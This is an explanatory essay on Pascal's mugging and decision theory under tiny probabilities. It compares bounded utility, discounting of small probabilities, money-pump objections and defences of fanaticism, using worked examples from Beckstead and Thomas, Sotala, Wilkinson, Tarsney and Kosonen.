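Each trade makes the prize ten times as large and adds hardly any risk, so refusing seems timid. But by accepting them all, the woman exchanges a guaranteed year of life for almost certain death that night. These trades illustrate Beckstead and Thomas's proof that every theory has an implication that is hard to accept. Beckstead and Thomas call a theory timid if it sometimes rules out a slight extra risk however large the gain, and reckless if it ranks a tiny chance of a large enough gain above any sure thing. On a theory that is neither, each ticket is better than the one before, but the last is not better than the first.

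Maximizing expected utility is reckless if utility is unbounded. The woman then takes every trade for the same reason that Pascal pays the mugger.

### A ceiling on value

Suppose no outcome can be worth more than U happy days to Pascal. If his credence in the mugger's promise is p, the promise is worth at most p × U happy days to him, whatever the mugger offers. If p is 10^-16 and U is 10^12, the limit is a ten-thousandth of a day, or about nine seconds of happiness, so Pascal should keep his wallet if it is worth a whole happy day to him.

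Extra days need not suddenly stop mattering at the ceiling. Their value can level off gradually, for example by this formula:

value of N days = U × N / (N + U)

For small N this is almost exactly N, and for very large N it approaches U. The table shows what the offer is worth to Pascal at different ceilings if his credence is 10^-16.

| Ceiling, in happy days | Value of a promise of 10^18 days | Most that any promise can be worth |
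|---|---|---|
| 10^12 | 0.0001 | 0.0001 |
| 10^16 | 0.99 | 1 |
| 10^18 | 50 | 100 |
| 10^20 | 99 | 10,000 |

Pascal still hands over his wallet with either of the two higher ceilings, so he needs a ceiling that is low as well as finite. Even a low ceiling does not stop every mugging, because, as a commenter on a forum post pointed out, there is always some price that a person with bounded utility will pay. At a ceiling of 10^12 days, Pascal would pay the mugger up to a thousandth of a livre.

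A ceiling also prevents infinite totals. Pascal's credences in all possible outcomes add up to 1, and he multiplies each by at most U, so his expected return cannot exceed U. Outcomes with a combined probability of one in a trillion can add at most a trillionth of U, however many there are. This is why de Blanc's theorems do not apply to bounded utility. The ceiling has to apply to the total Pascal receives, so that the mugger's Boss cannot get around it by dividing a promise among helpers. Infinitely many promises, each capped separately, could still add up to infinity.

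The dying woman does well with a ceiling. If hers is 10^12 years and she uses the formula above, she makes 15 trades and refuses the next, which leaves her with a 98.5 percent chance of living for 10^15 years.

A person can use a bounded utility function without thinking that lives or days lose their value. Beckstead and Thomas point out that she may hold that saving a million lives is exactly a million times as good as saving one, and still be so averse to risk that her utility levels off. A ceiling also need not change how she ranks outcomes that are certain. One commenter on the same post worried that an agent near its ceiling would cure 1,000,000 people of cancer and collect a dollar rather than cure 1,000,001. Another replied that one can compress all the utilities into a finite range without changing their order. The agent would still cure the extra person, and only its choices between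 gambles would change.

### What a ceiling costs

Those choices can be very strange. Suppose that 10^10 years of happy life would bring someone extremely close to her ceiling. In an example from Beckstead and Thomas, she chooses between two gambles on a fair coin. The first gives her 10^10 happy years on heads and an hour of misery on tails. The second gives 10^80 happy years on heads and an hour and one second of misery on tails. If she gains less from the extra years than she loses from the extra second, she has to choose the first.

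Yudkowsky's mugger makes a threat instead of a promise, so Pascal also needs a limit on how bad an outcome can be. Beckstead and Thomas find this harder to accept, because additional years of suffering do not seem to become less bad as they accumulate. If 10^10 years of suffering is already close to the limit, a person would rather face a 50 percent chance of 10^80 years than a 50.1 percent chance of 10^10 years.

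Their raffle example counts against every timid theory, whether or not it uses a ceiling. A person has one chance in ten of drawing a golden ticket, which sets off a mechanism that saves 1,000 lives. An engineer offers to make the mechanism save 10,000 lives, but the new version fails one time in 100, in which case it saves only 999. This is surely an improvement. The engineer then repeats the change, each time multiplying the lives saved by ten and saving one fewer if the mechanism fails, while the failure rate stays at one in 100. After 1,000 changes, the mechanism saves 10^1,003 lives with probability 0.099 and otherwise none. A theory that prefers the original mechanism to this one has to reject at least one of the changes.

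A ceiling can also make choices depend on events that nobody can affect. If it limits the value of the whole world, and distant galaxies contain many happy lives, then helping hundreds of millions of people out of poverty adds almost no value. In another of Beckstead and Thomas's examples, the citizens of a utopia believe that their ancestors lived equally well, but a few far-fetched conspiracy theories hold that earlier historians covered up a terrible past. The citizens can either give everyone alive a modest benefit if the past was good, or give a few people a similar benefit if a conspiracy theory is true. Suppose the first benefit would add a billionth of a unit of utility, because a good past puts the world so near its ceiling, and the second would add a full unit. The rule then favors the second option if the citizens' credence in the conspiracy theories exceeds about one in a billion,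 even though the ceiling was meant to keep far-fetched hypotheses from settling decisions.

Pascal may also doubt that value has a ceiling. If he weighs this doubt by expected utility as well, and gives the view that value is unbounded a weight of one in a million, the mugger only has to promise a million times as much. Beckstead and Thomas derive the general result from a theorem by the economist John Harsanyi. If a person's utility function is a weighted sum of the functions that different moral theories recommend, the sum is unbounded whenever one of those functions is. Pascal can avoid this by acting only on the theory he finds most credible, but he would then be ignoring a possibility because he thinks it unlikely.

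### Ignoring small probabilities

In 1714, Nicolaus Bernoulli suggested treating very small probabilities as zero to solve his own St. Petersburg problem. *Expected value theory is fanatical, but that's a good thing*, a post by the philosopher Hayden Wilkinson, lists Jean d'Alembert in 1761 and the Comte de Buffon in 1777 among later supporters of the idea. Nicholas Smith revived it in 2014, and in 2019 Bradley Monton named it Nicolausian discounting. In Monton's version, a person reduces small probabilities to zero and then maximizes expected utility.

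The rule doesn't change Pascal's credence in the mugger's story. If his threshold is one in a trillion and his credence is one in 10 quadrillion, he ignores the story, but strong enough evidence can still raise his credence above the threshold.

The obvious difficulty is where to put the threshold. Sotala (2015), in *Probabilities Small Enough To Ignore*, proposes tying it to what a person can expect to meet in a lifetime. People often justify expected utility by what happens in the long run. Someone who repeatedly takes a 10 percent chance of a dollar will average ten cents a time, so ten cents is a fair price. This justification fails if the long run is longer than her life. Sotala imagines a chance of one in 10^21 to create 10^100 happy lives. A person who took such a deal every second for 60 years would make about 1.9 billion deals, and the probability that none would ever pay off is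 0.999999999998. Sotala suggests ignoring a probability if

number of such deals in a lifetime × probability < 1

In another of Sotala's examples, an agent has a lifetime of 1,000 units of time. Action A takes one unit, succeeds one time in three and has an expected utility of 2. Action B takes three units and has an unimaginably large expected utility, but succeeds one time in 100 trillion. Action C takes five units, succeeds one time in 100 and has an expected utility of 20. The agent would expect only about three trillionths of a success from always choosing B, so it ignores B. It would expect two successes and 4,000 units of utility from always choosing C, against 2,000 units from A, so it chooses C. With only 400 units of time, it would expect less than one success from C and would have to choose A.

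Sotala admits that a limit of one expected event is probably too high, because most people can expect to have less than one serious car crash and should still wear seat belts. A lower limit, such as one in 1,000, would still justify wearing them, but a commenter objected that choosing it for this reason removes the problem by definition without solving it. Another commenter proposed a lottery for people who ignore chances of one in 10,000. Ten thousand of them take a ticket, and one, chosen at random, has to pay $20,000 while everyone else receives a dollar. Each player ignores the chance of losing and expects a free dollar, so they all agree to play, and the organizer makes $10,001.

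### Risks in small pieces

A more basic objection, which Hiller and Hasan's mugger noticed, is that anyone can divide a large risk into tiny ones. Suppose an unhealthy diet adds a one-in-a-million chance of each of a million diseases. Someone who considers the risks one at a time can ignore every one, but if they are independent, her chance of getting at least one disease is about 63 percent. Yoaav Isaacs argued in 2016 that Smith's version of the rule permits people to take arbitrarily high risks for arbitrarily small rewards, unless they also give up the principle that an option is better if it is better whatever happens.

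Good outcomes raise the same problem. Ten years of happy life could go in countless slightly different ways, each with a probability below the threshold. A person who ignored them all would see nothing to gain from living those years.

Beckstead and Thomas repair the rule by ranking outcomes from worst to best before ignoring any. In their version, called tail discounting, a person ignores the very best outcomes whose combined probability falls below the threshold, and does the same with the very worst, except to break ties. The diseases now count because together they are too probable to ignore, while the mugger's reward does not, however finely he divides it, because its total probability is one in 10 quadrillion.

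The repaired rule still ranks saving one life with a probability barely above the threshold over creating 10^80 good lives with a probability barely below it. A commenter on Sotala's post gave a version involving time, in which people who live for 80 years should ignore a near-infinite disaster that strikes every 80.01 years but devote their lives to preventing one that strikes every 79.99. Another replied that nobody knows exactly how long she will live, so her concern should fade gradually as the interval lengthens. But if the disaster is bad enough, even slight concern outweighs everything else, and the sudden change only happens at a longer interval.

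Above the threshold, the rule is as reckless as before if utility is unbounded. With a threshold of one in a million, the dying woman makes 13,808 trades before she refuses, and almost certainly dies that night anyway. Barrington (2022) notes in *Deontological decision theory* that, below the threshold, excluding improbable states leaves people indifferent between a small risk and a much smaller one, and between a bad outcome and a far worse one at the same risk. A tie-breaker helps only when nothing else is at stake, because a single dollar on the other side would outweigh it.

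### Money pumps

A money pump is a series of trades that leaves a person worse off than if she had never traded, even though she prefers to make each trade when it is offered. Petra Kosonen argued in 2024 that people who discount small probabilities can be exploited this way.

Suppose Pascal ignores chances below one in a million. Ticket A gives him a one in 100,000 chance of winning a billion happy days, and ticket B gives him one happy day for certain. He prefers A, which has an expected value of 10,000 days. Now suppose that whichever ticket he chooses is valid only if a 20-sided die lands on 20. His chance of winning with A falls to one in 2 million, so he ignores it and prefers B, which now has an expected value of a twentieth of a day.

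A trader gives Pascal ticket A and, before rolling the die, offers to exchange it for B for a fee worth a hundredth of a day. Pascal accepts. If the die lands on 20, A again has one chance in 100,000 of winning, and he pays a fee worth half a day to get it back. He then has the ticket he started with but has lost both fees. If the die lands on any other number, both tickets are worthless and he has lost the first fee. Either way, he would have done better not to trade.

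Pascal could escape this pump by looking ahead. If he knows he will want A back, he can see that the first trade gains him nothing. He could also choose a plan at the start and stick to it, keeping B after the die lands on 20 even though he would then prefer A. Kosonen considers several ways to avoid exploitation but concludes that the money pump still makes discounting less plausible.

People who accept long shots face a trap of their own, even if they look ahead. Tarsney (2026) describes it in *Small Probabilities and High Stakes*, and it is easiest to follow with St. Petersburg games that pay in happy days. Green uses a green coin, while Single Blue and Double Blue share a blue coin. For the same number of flips, Single Blue pays twice as much as Green and Double Blue pays four times as much. But anyone who chooses Double Blue may exchange her winnings for a game of Green after seeing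 how the blue coin landed. She knows that she will make the exchange, because her winnings will be finite and Green has an infinite expected return. She therefore treats Double Blue as if it were Green, and chooses Single Blue instead. However the blue coin lands, she gets half of what she would have had by choosing Double Blue and keeping her winnings.

A ceiling on utility prevents this, because Green would then have a finite value, and she would keep any prize worth more. A comment on *Why I'm a fanatic* argues that people who accept long shots are more prone to such choices than people with bounded utility.

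### Accepting the long shot

In philosophy, fanaticism is the willingness to accept any long shot if its payoff is large enough. *Tiny probabilities of great value* explains it with two worlds, Utopia and Mega Utopia. No matter how good Utopia is or how small the chance of Mega Utopia, a fanatic prefers that chance to a guaranteed Utopia if Mega Utopia is good enough.

The best-known defense of fanaticism is *In defense of fanaticism* (Wilkinson 2020, revised 2022). Wilkinson considers a donor who can either save a life or pay for speculative research with a tiny chance of producing vastly more value. He argues that people who refuse such long shots run into worse problems, beginning with a series of trades like the devil's, rather than simply appealing to expected value. According to *Summary: In Defence of Fanaticism*, he answers the objection that fanaticism is too counterintuitive to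 be true by saying that intuitions about probability are often misguided.

His next argument assumes that if a person prefers one gamble to another, she should still do so when all the payoffs are a million times smaller, which seems reasonable. According to the Global Priorities Institute's *Summary* of the paper, if she accepts this but rejects fanaticism, she must sometimes choose a payoff of 0.0000001 over an enormous payoff that is only very slightly less probable, however much the enormous payoff grows. She would also need impossibly precise probabilities to know which option is better.

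Wilkinson also argues that if a person cares about the total value of the world but refuses long shots, how she ranks her options can depend on how well people lived in ancient Egypt, even though neither option affects that. She might have to consult an Egyptologist before giving to charity. She may even know that she would prefer the safe option whatever she learned about the past, but still have to prefer the long shot until she learns it.

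Russell's *On two arguments for Fanaticism* (2021) examines this argument together with Beckstead and Thomas's similar one about distant space and time. Tarsney reports that the main difficulty is that principles supporting fanaticism when a gamble has finitely many possible outcomes contradict one another when it has infinitely many. A defender can restrict the principles to finite cases, but needs a reason for doing so. In *Egyptology and Fanaticism*, Wilkinson maintains that the premises of his argument can survive these objections.

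Fanaticism also supports Pascal's original wager, because a person who prefers a tiny chance of some vast finite reward to a sure thing should prefer the same chance of an infinite reward even more. Beckstead and Thomas imagine a civilization that can either build a utopia or keep looking for a way to create infinite value, which its scientists are almost sure is impossible. Unless the scientists are completely certain, a fanatical civilization devotes nearly all its resources to the search.

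Tarsney defends a position between fanaticism and its rejection. Suppose a black hole will destroy the Earth in 50 years, and humanity can build only one of two starships. The first will work only if theory A is true, which would mean the universe is full of other civilizations. The second will work only if theory B is true, which would mean humanity is alone. The theories are equally probable, and each person has the same prospects with either ship. Tarsney thinks people can reasonably choose the second ship, because it makes intelligent life far more likely to survive somewhere. If so, they can reasonably care about the chance of a good enough outcome as well as about average value, which some arguments for fanaticism assume is unreasonable.

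But Tarsney also argues that rejecting fanaticism in every case leads to circular preferences. *Summary: Against Anti-Fanaticism* describes two modified decision rules he offers people who want to reject it anyway. He himself concludes that rationality permits a range of attitudes to extreme risks and rules out only the most sweeping forms of fanaticism and its opposite. Pascal could then keep his wallet, but it would not follow that everyone who pays is irrational.

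Pascal can refuse the mugger without refusing every appeal to high stakes. *Summary: Tiny Probabilities and the Value of the Far Future* presents Kosonen's argument that discounting small probabilities protects people from Pascal's mugging but does not defeat longtermism.

### The same credence, imagined or supported

Most of these rules use only a credence and a payoff, regardless of where the credence came from. Suppose astronomers calculate from long records of asteroid impacts that a new telescope has one chance in 10 trillion of saving humanity. Pascal gives the same credence to a savior he has just made up, who asks him for as much money as the telescope would cost. A threshold of one in a trillion excludes both. A ceiling gives both the same maximum value, and a fanatic is equally willing to pay for either if the stakes are equal. To favor the telescope, Pascal needs more than a single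 credence for each. He might use a narrow range of credences for the telescope and a wide one for the savior, or notice that the savior could as easily reward him for keeping his money.

Sotala's rule can even favor the imagined case, because it counts how many similar deals a person could make in a lifetime. The number of muggers is limited, but Pascal can invent a new benefactor every second. If he gives each one a credence of one in a billion, he can expect about two to be real over 60 years, which is enough to pass the test. To prevent this, he would have to count only offers that someone has actually made, but Sotala's formula doesn't include that restriction.

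Evidence that changes Pascal's credence can change his decision under these rules. Suppose a display of the mugger's powers raises that credence from 10^-16 to 10^-11. With a ceiling of 10^12 days, the offer is then worth up to ten days, so Pascal should hand over one wallet but not 11. If he instead uses a threshold of one in a trillion and no ceiling, his credence is now above the threshold, so the story counts in full and the mugger can ask for everything he owns.

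An unjustified rise in credence has the same effect. If picturing the Seventh Dimension made Pascal 1 percent confident in it, the offer could be worth 10 billion days under the same ceiling, and no plausible threshold would exclude the offer.
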